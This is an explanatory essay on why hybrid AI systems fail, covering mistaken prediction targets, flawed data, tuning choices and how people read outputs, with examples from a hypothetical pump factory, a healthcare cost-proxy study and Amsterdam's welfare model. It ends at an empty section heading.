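# Wrong tasks, poor data, bad settings and misread results as causes of AI failure

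## What a hybrid intelligent system is and where it can go wrong

In a hybrid intelligent system, a learned model, hand-written rules and a human decision-maker together produce the result. Lenders, hospitals and factories use such systems. The model turns measurements into a score, the rules turn the score into an alarm or a recommendation, and a person decides what to do about it. A bad outcome may come from what the builders asked the model to predict, the data they trained it on, the settings they chose, or how the person read the output. Researchers disagree about which cause matters most, and their fields use the word "hybrid" in different ways.

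### Two meanings of "hybrid"

Engineers mostly use "hybrid intelligent system" to mean a mixture of techniques. *Hybrid intelligent systems*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes designs that combine two or more branches of artificial intelligence, such as neural networks, fuzzy logic and expert systems. A neural network is a model that adjusts a large set of numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. Fuzzy logic is a way of writing rules in graded terms, so a machine can count as "hot" to degree 0.7 instead of just hot or not.

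Abraham's *Intelligent Systems* explains why the two are combined. A neural network learns well from samples, but it is very hard to add an expert's prior knowledge to it because its knowledge is spread across the weights. Experts can write and read fuzzy rules, but the rules do not adapt by themselves. In one much-studied design, the adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system, experts supply the rules and training then tunes the numbers in them, such as the temperature at which "hot" begins.

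Some hybrid systems run two techniques side by side with no contact between them, and others fuse them into a single model. In designs that Abraham calls hierarchical, each layer feeds the next, and poor performance in one layer directly affects the final output. A system that passes a score to a rule and then to a person is layered in this way.

Researchers in information systems and human-computer interaction use a similar term, "hybrid intelligence", for a combination of people and machines. Ryjov (2022), for instance, uses it for human-computer systems in *Problems of hybrid intelligence systems development*. In the best-known definition, from *Hybrid Intelligence* by Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019), people and AI pursue complex goals together, reach better results than either could separately, and keep improving by learning from each other. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*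 (2026) still calls this "the established definition", although *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) also quotes a rival one that emphasizes augmenting people instead of replacing them.

Prakash and Mathewson (2020), in *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, object to requiring that the human and the machine learn from each other. That requirement would exclude Teachable Machine, a tool with which a user trains an image classifier by showing it examples, because the user learns nothing new. They prefer to count any system that draws on both human and machine intelligence at any point in its life cycle. By that definition, practically every AI system is hybrid, since people gather the data and fix the bugs even when nobody supervises the output.

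The definition from Dellermann and colleagues makes success a condition of hybrid intelligence. It therefore excludes the cases of most interest in a study of failure, such as a doctor who does worse with a model than alone. The wider definition includes those cases, but it also includes a cat-photo classifier that nobody consults before acting. The systems discussed here combine a learned model with written rules and have a person, the operator, who acts on the output. They count as hybrid whether or not the combination works.

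### From a need to a decision

A hypothetical factory illustrates the steps. It runs 200 pumps for 50 weeks a year, which gives 10,000 pump-weeks. Of these, 100 are followed by a breakdown within seven days. The managers want fewer unplanned stoppages, so they commission a system in which a model scores every pump each week, a rule turns high scores into alarms, and an engineer decides whether to stop the pump.

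A model cannot predict "fewer stoppages", so someone has to turn that goal into a task specification, which states what the model must predict or do, for whom, when, and how to score success. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) identifies three decisions in this step: the prediction target (the quantity the builders train the model to predict), the inputs, and the population of cases. In the factory, the target might be "a breakdown in the next seven days", with vibration, temperature and hours since the last service as inputs, and every pump now running as the population.

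Often nobody has measured the quantity that matters, so the builders use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff, cannot measure that, and ends up predicting sales figures. The factory could likewise end up predicting repair orders instead of breakdowns, because repair orders are easier to count, but engineers also open them for routine work. CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted guide to data-mining projects, makes translating the goal into something measurable part of its first step, "business understanding". Passi and Barocas, who spent six months observing a corporate data science team, complain that the guide barely explains how to do this.

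The builders next need data in which each example has a label, or recorded answer. Here the label is whether the maintenance staff logged a breakdown in the week after the measurements. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, describes the general procedure, which statisticians call supervised classification. The builders start with objects whose measurements and true classes they already know, and use them to derive a rule for assigning new objects to classes. "Supervised" refers to an imagined supervisor who supplied the true classes, which in the factory is whoever filled in the log at the end of the shift.

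Training then fits the model to these examples. Write $s_i$ for the model's score on pump-week $i$, a number between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ for the label, which is 1 if a breakdown followed and 0 if it did not. A common measure of the misfit, and the one Abraham uses, is the sum of squared gaps:

$$E = \sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

The training procedure changes the weights step by step to reduce $E$. The aim is not to reach zero, because real records contain noise, and a model that reproduces every quirk in last year's pump records will do badly on next year's.

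The model does not learn every setting from the training examples. People or a search procedure choose the hyperparameters, such as the number of layers in the network or how long to train. The builders try several values and compare the results on validation data, which are records kept out of training. They can use the same records to pick the decision threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. Finally, they measure the finished system on test data, which played no part in any earlier choice. With three past years of records, the factory could use one year for training, one for validation and one for testing.

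Why keep a third set? If the builders try fifty settings and keep the one that does best on the validation year, part of its lead is luck, and only fresh records will show how much. European law draws the same lines. Under the AI Act, in the text of the European Commission's *Article 3*, training data serve to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune the parameters it does not learn, and testing data to give an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. (The same article uses "operator" for providers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain, not for the person who reads the output.)

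Even a clean test set can miss labelling errors. Passi and Barocas point out that if the same process labelled the training and test data, the test measures how well the model predicts the label, which may not be the true outcome. For example, if the night shift never logs its breakdowns, a model that learns to give night-shift pumps low scores will do very well on the test.

Accuracy can also be a misleading measure. A system that never raises an alarm is correct for 9,900 of the factory's 10,000 pump-weeks, so it is 99% accurate but misses every breakdown. More useful measures are the share of breakdowns that the system flags and the share of its alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value.

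Once the system is in use, the written rules determine how it acts on the score. A rule might raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds the threshold, unless the pump already has a service booked that week. The engineer weighs the alarm against the production schedule and her own inspection, then stops the pump or lets it run. Dellermann and colleagues would call this last step AI in the loop of human intelligence. Human intelligence was in the loop of AI earlier, when people labelled the records and tuned the hyperparameters. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which the factory would not be hybrid. It calls a system hybrid only when the person could not have formed the same judgement without the system's representations, and an engineer who listens to the bearings might well have reached hers unaided.

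### Faults, errors and failures

The terms "fault", "error" and "failure", which people use loosely, need separate definitions. A fault is something wrong inside the system, such as a vibration sensor that a contractor fixed to the wrong bearing. An error is a wrong output, such as a low score for a pump that is about to break down. A failure is harm or a missed purpose, such as when the pump seizes mid-shift or the engineer halts production to open up a healthy one.

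The distinction comes from the study of dependable computing, and its standard statement is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. They define an "error" as any part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure later, so even a corrupted reading that has not yet influenced a score counts as one.

Faults, errors and failures do not always follow one another. A fault can lie dormant, as the misplaced sensor does until that bearing starts to wear. Many errors never become failures because a later step catches them. For example, the engineer checks a false alarm, finds nothing, and loses only a few minutes. A failure can also occur without a wrong output, if the engineer dismisses a correct alarm.

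Learned models can also give wrong outputs when the system has no fault, simply because the event they predict is uncertain. The older vocabulary fits this case badly. Suppose ten pumps each score 0.3 and three of them break down. The scores are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If the alarm threshold is 0.25, all ten pumps set off alarms and seven of the alarms are false, but a technician who searched the system for a fault would find none.

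Two details in the definitions from Avižienis and colleagues bear on the dispute over causes. They say a system can meet its specification and still fail if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. They also define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which implies that somebody has to decide where to stop tracing causes. The score was too low because the sensor was on the wrong bearing. It was there because the contractor had no drawing, and he had no drawing because nobody had listed sensor placement as part of the task. An investigator could call any of these the fault.

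### Four places for failure to enter, and who thinks each decisive

On the factory's chain from need to decision, failure can enter at four points.

1. When the managers state the task, they may settle on a target, such as repair orders, that does not match the breakdowns they want to prevent.
2. When staff collect and label the records, they may leave breakdowns out or draw on pumps unlike the ones now running.
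3. When the builders choose the hyperparameters and the threshold, they may keep values that did well on the validation year by luck, or that produce more alarms than anyone can inspect.
4. When the engineer reads the output, she may take an alarm for a certainty, or silence for a clean bill of health.

Other researchers who classify AI failures cut the list differently, but each of these four points has a research tradition behind it.

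Statisticians and social scientists who study problem formulation emphasize the task as a cause of failure. Part of Hand's argument is a comparison, on ten randomly selected data sets, between linear discriminant analysis, a very early method that separates classes with a straight boundary, and the best result he could find in the literature. He measured both against the crude rule of always guessing the most common class. On the data set named Pima, that rule was wrong 35.0% of the time, the linear method 22.1% and the best method 19.8%, so the linear method achieved 85% of the available improvement, the lowest share among the ten data sets. If a more sophisticated method removes only the last two or three percentage points of error, a badly drawn class definition or a false assumption about which mistakes are more serious can easily outweigh that gain. Hand calls this "problem uncertainty".

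He also reports the main objection to his own figures, which is that where error rates are small, the simple method can make several times as many mistakes as the best one, and nearly six times as many on one data set. The comparison also dates from 2006, before deep learning changed what elaborate methods could do with images and text. Passi and Barocas, writing about fairness, reach a similar view. They argue that whether a project counts as fair often depends as much on how the team posed the problem as on any property of the finished model.

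Data-quality researchers look for the cause of failure one step later, in the data. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked on high-stakes applications such as cancer detection. They asked about "data cascades", their term for data problems that compound and cause harm later. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. In one case, developers used clean images to train models for detecting eye disease, and the models failed in use when images had small specks of dust on them. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and those it is later used on. The percentages show that data cascades were common among these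 practitioners, whom the team recruited partly through professional networks and personal contacts. They don't show whether poor data is a more common cause of failure than badly chosen tasks or settings, because the interviews were about data.

The two camps overlap more than they appear to. Hand's problem uncertainty includes the case where future objects differ from those in the training set, which a data-quality researcher would call a data problem.

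Researchers in experimental method think the settings deserve more suspicion than they get. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the range of hyperparameters a researcher searches can change which of two algorithms looks better. A factory that bought its model based on such a comparison might have bought the worse one. But this evidence concerns conclusions in research papers, and it doesn't directly show that bad settings lead to failures such as a seized pump.

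Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, focus on how people use a system's output. In their view, the system can fail at this step even if its model is good. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and say it can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag, is a form of misuse. Trust, workload and perceived risk all influence how people use automation, but Parasuraman and Riley think individuals differ so much that their behaviour is hard to predict.

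Researchers in system safety reject the question. Their field developed around complex engineered systems, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes its pioneer, Nancy Leveson, who defines system safety as "the management of hazards". A hazard is a state of the whole system that comes before a loss. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI and treats safety as an emergent property that engineers can control only across the whole system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that accidents can happen even when every component meets its functional specification.

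Suppose that in the factory, the model scores a worn pump correctly on Monday morning and the rule raises the alarm. The engineer's instructions give her until Friday to deal with alarms, so she plans the inspection for Thursday, but the pump seizes on Wednesday. Nobody broke a rule and no output was wrong, so a search for the part that failed would find nothing. A safety engineer would ask what allowed the pump to run for two days after an alarm, and would redesign the system to prevent it. Someone who studies problem formulation could answer that the task specification was at fault, because it has to state by when a prediction must lead to action, and this one evidently did not.

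## The view that failures begin with the wrong task

A model can predict its target almost perfectly and still be useless to the people who paid for it if the target was the wrong one. Researchers who think failures begin with the wrong task believe this happens often. In their view, better data and settings do little to help, because they only make the model better at predicting the wrong target. Hand holds a version of this view, as do Passi and Barocas.

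*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) presents the most sweeping version of this view. It covers systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then use the prediction to make a decision about that person, such as whether to grant a defendant bail. Wang and colleagues found 47 likely examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight in depth. They conclude that nobody should treat such a system as legitimate until its developers have justified it. They chose the eight because the decisions were serious and the systems widespread, so the cases are good evidence of how tasks go wrong but can't reliably show how often this happens.

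These works describe four mechanisms. A proxy can differ from the real aim. Builders can supply a prediction when someone needs to know what effect an action would have. Earlier decisions can shape the outcomes in the records. And the available information may be too limited for the task.

### A proxy that departs from the aim

Suppose the pump factory keeps incomplete records of breakdowns, but its purchasing department logs every new pump. The builders therefore choose "pump replaced in the next seven days" as the target. In a typical year the factory replaces 40 of its 200 pumps because they have turned five years old, and 10 because they broke down beyond repair. The other 90 breakdowns end in a repair. So 50 of the 10,000 pump-weeks are labeled positive.

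Age is the easiest pattern to find in these records, so the model learns the maintenance calendar, which the engineer already had. It gives a high score to any pump about to turn five and a low score to every other pump. On the test year, it flags 40 of the 50 replacements and raises no false alarms, so its positive predictive value is 100%. It is right for 9,990 of the 10,000 pump-weeks, an accuracy of 99.9%. It misses all 100 breakdowns, assuming that no pump breaks down in the week of its planned replacement.

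When a system is built for the wrong task, the test labels share the flaw, as with the night shift's unlogged breakdowns, so the test cannot reveal it. The builders may have done every step after choosing the task well.

Wang and colleagues use "construct" for the thing that matters and "target-construct mismatch" for the gap between it and the target. The table lists five of the eight systems they studied.

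| System | What the decision-maker wants to know | What the model predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release or bail amount |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or several referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| Navigate | Dropping out of college | Varies by college, for example enrolment until next autumn | Whether to offer help |
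| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Place in a high-risk care programme |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure, and at what rate |

Re-arrest depends on where police patrol as well as what defendants do, so a model can predict re-arrest accurately and still misjudge who is dangerous.

A target can have the right name and still be defined arbitrarily. Lenders commonly say that a customer has "defaulted" after three months of missed payments. Hand points out that the three-month threshold is a choice, and that four months might work better if the economy changed. He quotes a definition of a good credit-card account that requires, among other things, activity in six of the last ten months and purchases of more than $50 in at least three of the last 24. A team that works hard for the last half-point of accuracy under such a definition may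 be fitting its quirks. Hand also complains that analysts often fit a model by one criterion, judge it by another, and then use it where a third one matters.

Proxies can also form chains. Passi and Barocas observed a company whose subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold them to dealers as "leads". Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying. The team decided that a good lead for a dealer was one that the dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their approval records, though, so the team used credit scores instead, because according to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. The goal of keeping dealers happy had become a question of whether a person scored above 500. Each step was reasonable, but the final target ignored differences between dealers,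 which the earlier target was meant to capture.

### Health costs in place of health needs

The best evidence for the task view comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that selects patients for a programme of extra care. Wang and colleagues identify the software as Optum's ImpactPro. The programme is meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicts each patient's medical costs and uses them as a stand-in for need. It does not use race as an input.

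Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital for 2013 to 2015. They had the software's scores, the patients' later costs, and measures of their health, including the number of active chronic conditions. They could therefore check the scores against costs, which were the software's target, and against the health measures, which were closer to its aim.

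The software predicted cost, its target, well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the score was a poor measure of health. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year, partly because they had less access to care, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost.

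To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They repeatedly replaced the healthiest White patient above the cutoff with the sickest Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new models on the same data to predict total costs, avoidable costs (such as emergency visits) or the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total costs and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost reduced that excess by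 84%, to 7,758.

The researchers kept the data and changed only the target, so the difference is hard to attribute to anything else. Few studies of AI failure isolate a cause this clearly. MITRE's *Turning Lemons into Reflux*, a catalogue of AI failures, nevertheless lists the same case under training data. Unequal care had certainly affected the records, but the same records produced a much better selection once the target changed, so cleaning them was not the only remedy or even the most obvious one. Chronic conditions are also a proxy, since a person who never sees a doctor receives no diagnoses.

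### A prediction where someone needs the effect of an action

The engineer doesn't really want to know which pumps will break down. She wants to know where a service would do most good. Write $r$ for the chance that a pump breaks down this week if nobody touches it, and $r'$ for the chance if she services it. The benefit of the service is

$$b = r - r'$$

A model trained on breakdowns can at best estimate $r$.

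Suppose that over the year, 20 pump-weeks involve a cracked casing, and a service lowers the breakdown risk only from 0.6 to 0.5. Another 20 involve a dry bearing, and a service lowers the risk from 0.3 to 0.05. The crew has time for 20 services. If the engineer follows the risk scores, she services the cracked casings and prevents 20 × 0.1 = 2 breakdowns. If she services the dry bearings instead, she prevents 20 × 0.25 = 5. Following the scores therefore leads to three more breakdowns, even though the scores are exactly right.

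Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who is very likely to leave college because her family is moving to another city. Extra tutoring would do little for her but might greatly help a student with a lower risk score who is struggling with the work. They add that a decision based on a prediction can change the predicted outcome. A judge who sets higher bail because a model predicts reoffending may make reoffending more likely. Developers need experiments or further assumptions to learn such effects, and in lending they may wait years to see who repays. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) likewise criticises the habit of treating prediction as an isolated task and argues for designing and evaluating these systems as interventions.

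Some economists think the worry is overdone. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose argument Wang and colleagues discuss, compare many policy decisions to deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't change the weather, so a forecast is all you need. The comparison holds if an action removes the same fraction $k$ of the risk $r$ in every case. The benefit is then $b = kr$, and ranking by risk gives the same order as ranking by benefit. Wang and colleagues report that they found no real problem in which causal questions could be ignored, and they reject even Kleinberg's main example, hip and knee replacement. But their claim is about decisions over people. A factory where servicing a machine fixes nearly every fault would come close to the umbrella case.

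### Outcomes that earlier decisions shaped

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of this kind. In the 1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived.

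Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule described the records accurately, but a hospital that relied on it to send asthmatics home would have deprived them of the care that had kept their death rate low.

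The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, because it had probably learned the same rule and they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable kind of model on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It draws a separate graph for the contribution of each input, so a doctor can find the asthma effect and correct it. (Wang and colleagues describe the asthma case as a readmission model. The 2015 paper also covers readmission, but the asthma model predicted death.)

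Adding another ten thousand patients from the same hospitals would not have helped, because it would only have strengthened the pattern. The hospital needed to know which patients would die if sent home, but the records showed who died under existing care. Readable models help only if somebody recognises the odd result, and the asthma result was easy for a doctor to spot.

*Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* classes the pneumonia case as a self-defeating prophecy, in which an apparently accurate forecast of low risk leads to a bad triage decision. It also describes a self-fulfilling prophecy about unemployment. An employment office might, for instance, give less help to people whom a model rates as unlikely to find work, who would then stay out of work as predicted. A common proposal is to build the effect of the prediction into the model. The paper argues that this often leads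 to undesirable results. The unemployment example shows why it might, because a model that accounted for the reduced help would be more accurate but the applicant would still have no job.

Past decisions can also keep outcomes out of the records. A bank wants a rule for all loan applicants, but it knows whether loans were repaid only for the applicants its old rule accepted. Hand notes that this problem is so common in consumer finance that it has its own name, "reject inference".

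### Information that cannot support the task

Sometimes the target is right and nobody can predict it from what is on record. Of the ten pumps that each scored 0.3, three broke down, so a rule that treats all ten alike will be wrong at least three times. In general, if $p(x)$ is the true share of cases with readings $x$ that end in a breakdown, then no rule can have an error rate below

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(p(x),\, 1 - p(x)\big)\right]$$

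The Bayes error rate is the lowest error rate any model can achieve when predicting a given target from given inputs. A better algorithm can bring a model closer to this limit, but only different inputs or a different target can change it.

CarCorp had a similar problem. It had credit scores for only about 10% of its leads, and these were ranges rather than exact scores. One common range, 476 to 525, straddled the key threshold of 500. Passi and Barocas report that the data scientist's models for this group did at best slightly better than chance. Free tax statistics by postal area did not help. The team considered buying commercial credit data but could not tell in advance whether it would be useful, and two months later the company halted the project.

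The data scientist blamed the data, while the business analyst blamed the problem itself. The analyst argued that people came to CarCorp when they had trouble getting credit, and that credit goes bad for many reasons no form records, such as gambling or divorce. Two applicants could match on age, income and housing costs and still have "wildly different credit scores". Both explanations have some merit. Richer data might have reduced the minimum achievable error, but the team could have checked whether its records separated such applicants before it spent months on models.

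Wang and colleagues think the minimum error in predicting social outcomes is generally high. They cite a study by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did. A simple model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Wang and colleagues take this, together with other research, as a sign that much of what happens to people can't be predicted from their files, though on its own it might only mean that COMPAS is a poor model. They consider physical systems more predictable, which suggests that prediction is more likely to succeed in the pump factory than in a bail court.

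### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam knew most of these dangers and tried hard to avoid them. Its Smart Check model was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) reports that the city hoped to break with a decade of discriminatory algorithms. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis, for which the city shared its code and ran the reporters' tests on its own data.

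The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers. The model was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy". The labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that staff could interpret the term subjectively. The model was therefore learning, at least in part, what had made officials suspicious. More than half of the training cases were labeled investigation worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the welfare population.

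The city's choice of error measure determined which group the model appeared to treat worse. Of the applicants the first model flagged, 39.60% of the Dutch and 33.33% of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly, so by that measure the Dutch fared worse. But it wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of all Dutch ones. The city adopted the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Most of the gap disappeared after the city reweighted the training data, for example by giving more weight to Western applicants whom staff had found worth investigating and less to their non-Western counterparts.

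In the summer of 2023, the city tried the adjusted model on live applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias came back in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, and the share of flagged cases that deserved investigation barely changed from the old process. The city shelved the project that November.

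The city's own pages are more favorable. Its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes the model as better than a staff member at judging which applications to investigate, but it also describes the pilot as still under way. A project overview on openresearch.amsterdam calls the pilot's results positive on the chosen measures and attributes the pilot's end to the city council's concerns. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing here because it gives figures, although it had to rely on totals that the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

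The case partly supports the task view. A label that records officials' suspicions is a poor measure of whether someone is entitled to welfare, and reweighting by nationality doesn't change that. But Lighthouse Reports thinks the alarm threshold, a score of 0.56, was probably too low, and that raising it would easily have prevented the excess investigations. The gap between 50% and 7% is a data problem, and nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

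### If every target is a proxy

Wang and colleagues concede that some gap between target and construct will nearly always remain. One can therefore object that if every target is a proxy, successful systems have proxy targets too, so having one explains neither success nor failure.

Defenders of this view reply that some proxies are measurably worse than others. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* recommends checking whether a proposed target predicts other outcomes it should be related to, which social scientists call predictive validity. The factory could check which candidate target tracks the hours of unplanned stoppage on each production line, a measure no model was trained on. "Pump replaced" would clearly fail, while "Breakdown in the shift log" might do reasonably well even though the night shift leaves gaps in the log. Obermeyer and colleagues made the same kind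 of comparison between costs and chronic conditions, and found which target was worse and by how much.

SiliconANGLE's *Trust but verify* (2019) reports a similar anecdote from industry. Ted Dunning of the software company MapR recalls a video recommender that first learned from clicks and did poorly, because people gave their videos terrible titles. His team switched to views of at least 30 seconds and, he says, the recommendations became 400 to 500 percent more valuable. He does not say how they measured value, so the claim that the recommendations improved is more believable than the figure.

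The reply works only where someone can measure something closer to the aim than the proxies under comparison. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of abandoned AI systems, describes two projects that had no usable measure of their target. One was meant to identify high-risk labour operations, and its developers had considered using lists of illegal fishing vessels as a stand-in. The other was an algorithm for predicting criminality. In such cases the objection has force because nobody can tell which proxy is best, and the sensible conclusion is not to build the system yet.

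### Writing the task down, and being free to stop

The easiest remedy is to write out the task before anyone touches the data. For the factory, a statement might read: "Every Monday, list the ten running pumps where a service this week would prevent the most unplanned stoppage. The engineer inspects them by Tuesday night. We count stoppage hours per line and compare them with last year's." This statement rules out "pump replaced" as a target and ranks pumps by the benefit of servicing them instead of their risk of failure. Its inspection deadline addresses the delay that let a pump seize two days after its alarm. A full version would also state how much worse a missed breakdown is than a false alarm.

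Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, propose a more formal procedure. A team starts with a "value hypothesis" that states the intended outcome, the proxies the team can measure early, and the safety and legal limits that must hold. The team also sets thresholds in advance, and the project moves from trial to rollout only if it meets them. These thresholds are provisional, because only use can show whether the system is worth having. The framework is based on interviews, workshops and surveys with Swedish companies and public agencies, so it reflects what practitioners consider good practice. The study did not test whether projects run this way fail less often.

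Builders can also train quick models on several candidate targets and compare them, as in the health-cost study. This is the only remedy in this group with strong quantitative evidence, and that evidence comes from one application.

Each candidate should be compared with a simple baseline. If the factory had scored its maintenance calendar as if it were a model, the calendar would also have reached 99.9%, and someone would have questioned whether the model was useful. Hand's comparison of methods supports this practice, as does an older experiment he cites, in which rules based on a single variable came within about three percentage points of a full decision tree on most data sets. Holte, who ran that experiment, says in *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006), a reply to Hand, that simple rules deserve serious consideration in any application. According to Wang and colleagues, the credit-scoring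 company FICO chose simpler regression models after finding that complex ones did only slightly better.

Other statisticians thought that Hand had overstated the point. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected a rich set of examples of complex models failing in practice. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, argued that a method can be overhyped and still represent important progress, citing the reading of handwritten postal codes. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, accepted that example, reasoning that handwriting probably changes little over time. So a baseline shows how much a complicated model adds, which is sometimes a great deal.

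Users belong in the discussion because they know what the terms mean. SiliconANGLE reports that one financial firm wanted to automate the analysis of requests for proposals, which involved about 40 attributes that the team thought everyone understood. When a contractor checked, people's definitions agreed only about 20 percent of the time. At CarCorp, the analysts did not fully understand how dealers made their decisions. Amsterdam did consult its Participatieraad, a council that represented the people most affected, which warned about bias and named variables that might discriminate. The developers made changes before the pilot, openresearch.amsterdam says, but the pilot still went badly. Welfare recipients could tell the city which inputs looked unfair, but they could hardly have known that the model would behave differently on live cases.

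Finally, someone needs the authority to reject a project. *AI cannot predict the future*, an essay that accompanies *Against Predictive Optimization*, lists 27 questions that a developer or critic can ask about a proposed system. In practice, projects tend to be stopped late. Chappidi and Singh examined 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and found that 85% had already gone into use. The database relies on public reports, which are more likely to cover deployed systems. To learn about systems abandoned earlier, the researchers also surveyed practitioners. The 28 usable replies described 12 abandoned projects, many of which had stopped before deployment, and five that respondents thought should have been stopped but were not. Most respondents knew of no formal process in their organisation for deciding whether to build a system at all. Four reported trouble establishing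 the correct answers for their training cases, and two of those four continued to the modelling stage before giving up.

These figures give only modest support to the idea that the wrong task is the usual cause of failure. Development problems of all kinds contributed to about a quarter of the 91 incidents, and most of those were recorded only as poor performance. Ethical objections came up in 81 of the 91. A mistaken target could have caused many of the complaints about performance or bias, but the database does not show whether it did, because outsiders rarely see how a team chose its target.

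Stopping a project need not be final. The developers of the labour-operations project said they might return to it if they found partners working on the front line. The factory's managers could likewise build nothing this year and spend the money on getting the night shift to log its breakdowns.

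## The view that failures begin with the data

Data-quality researchers would tell a factory to fix its night shift's record-keeping even if managers had picked the right target for the model. A model learns whatever the records contain, so a team can choose the right task and still build a bad system if the records leave out important cases, carry wrong labels or come from machines unlike the ones now running. Teams tend to notice these flaws late because the test records usually share them with the training records.

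### Why data work gets neglected

Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners between May and July 2020, and nearly all had been through at least one data cascade. The team sorted the cascades by what set them off. In the interviews, 54.7% of practitioners described a cascade that began when a system built on tidy data was used in the physical world, and 43.4% described one that began when developers made decisions about a subject they did not know well. Conflicting incentives between developers and data collectors were a trigger for 32.1%, and poor documentation for 20.8%. These groups overlap because many practitioners described several cascades.

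These practitioners knew that data mattered, but new models led to publications and jobs, while hardly anyone tracked improvements to a data set. University courses used small, clean data sets, so graduates had never collected or repaired one. Clients wanted high accuracy but resisted paying for careful labelling.

Seventy-four percent of the practitioners had to gather data from scratch, often through nurses, farmers or wildlife patrollers who already had full-time work. One conservation researcher received location data recorded every hour instead of every five minutes because people in the field had forgotten to change a setting in a GPS app. A community health worker in India said the pay was 3,000 rupees a month whether or not the records were good.

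Accuracy and AUC measure how well a model fits the records, so they don't reveal where the records misrepresent the world. Cascades that began with the physical world could take two or three years to surface, nearly always after the system was in use.

More experienced organisations have similar trouble. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews held between April and June 2026 with 16 practitioners from nine organisations, most of them in the car industry. Each team could vouch for its own data source, model or check, but nobody was responsible for the chain that connected them. A defect could therefore pass through several stages that each looked correct. Like the earlier interviews, these were about data, so they can't be used to rank it against other causes.

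### Cases and groups that never reach the records

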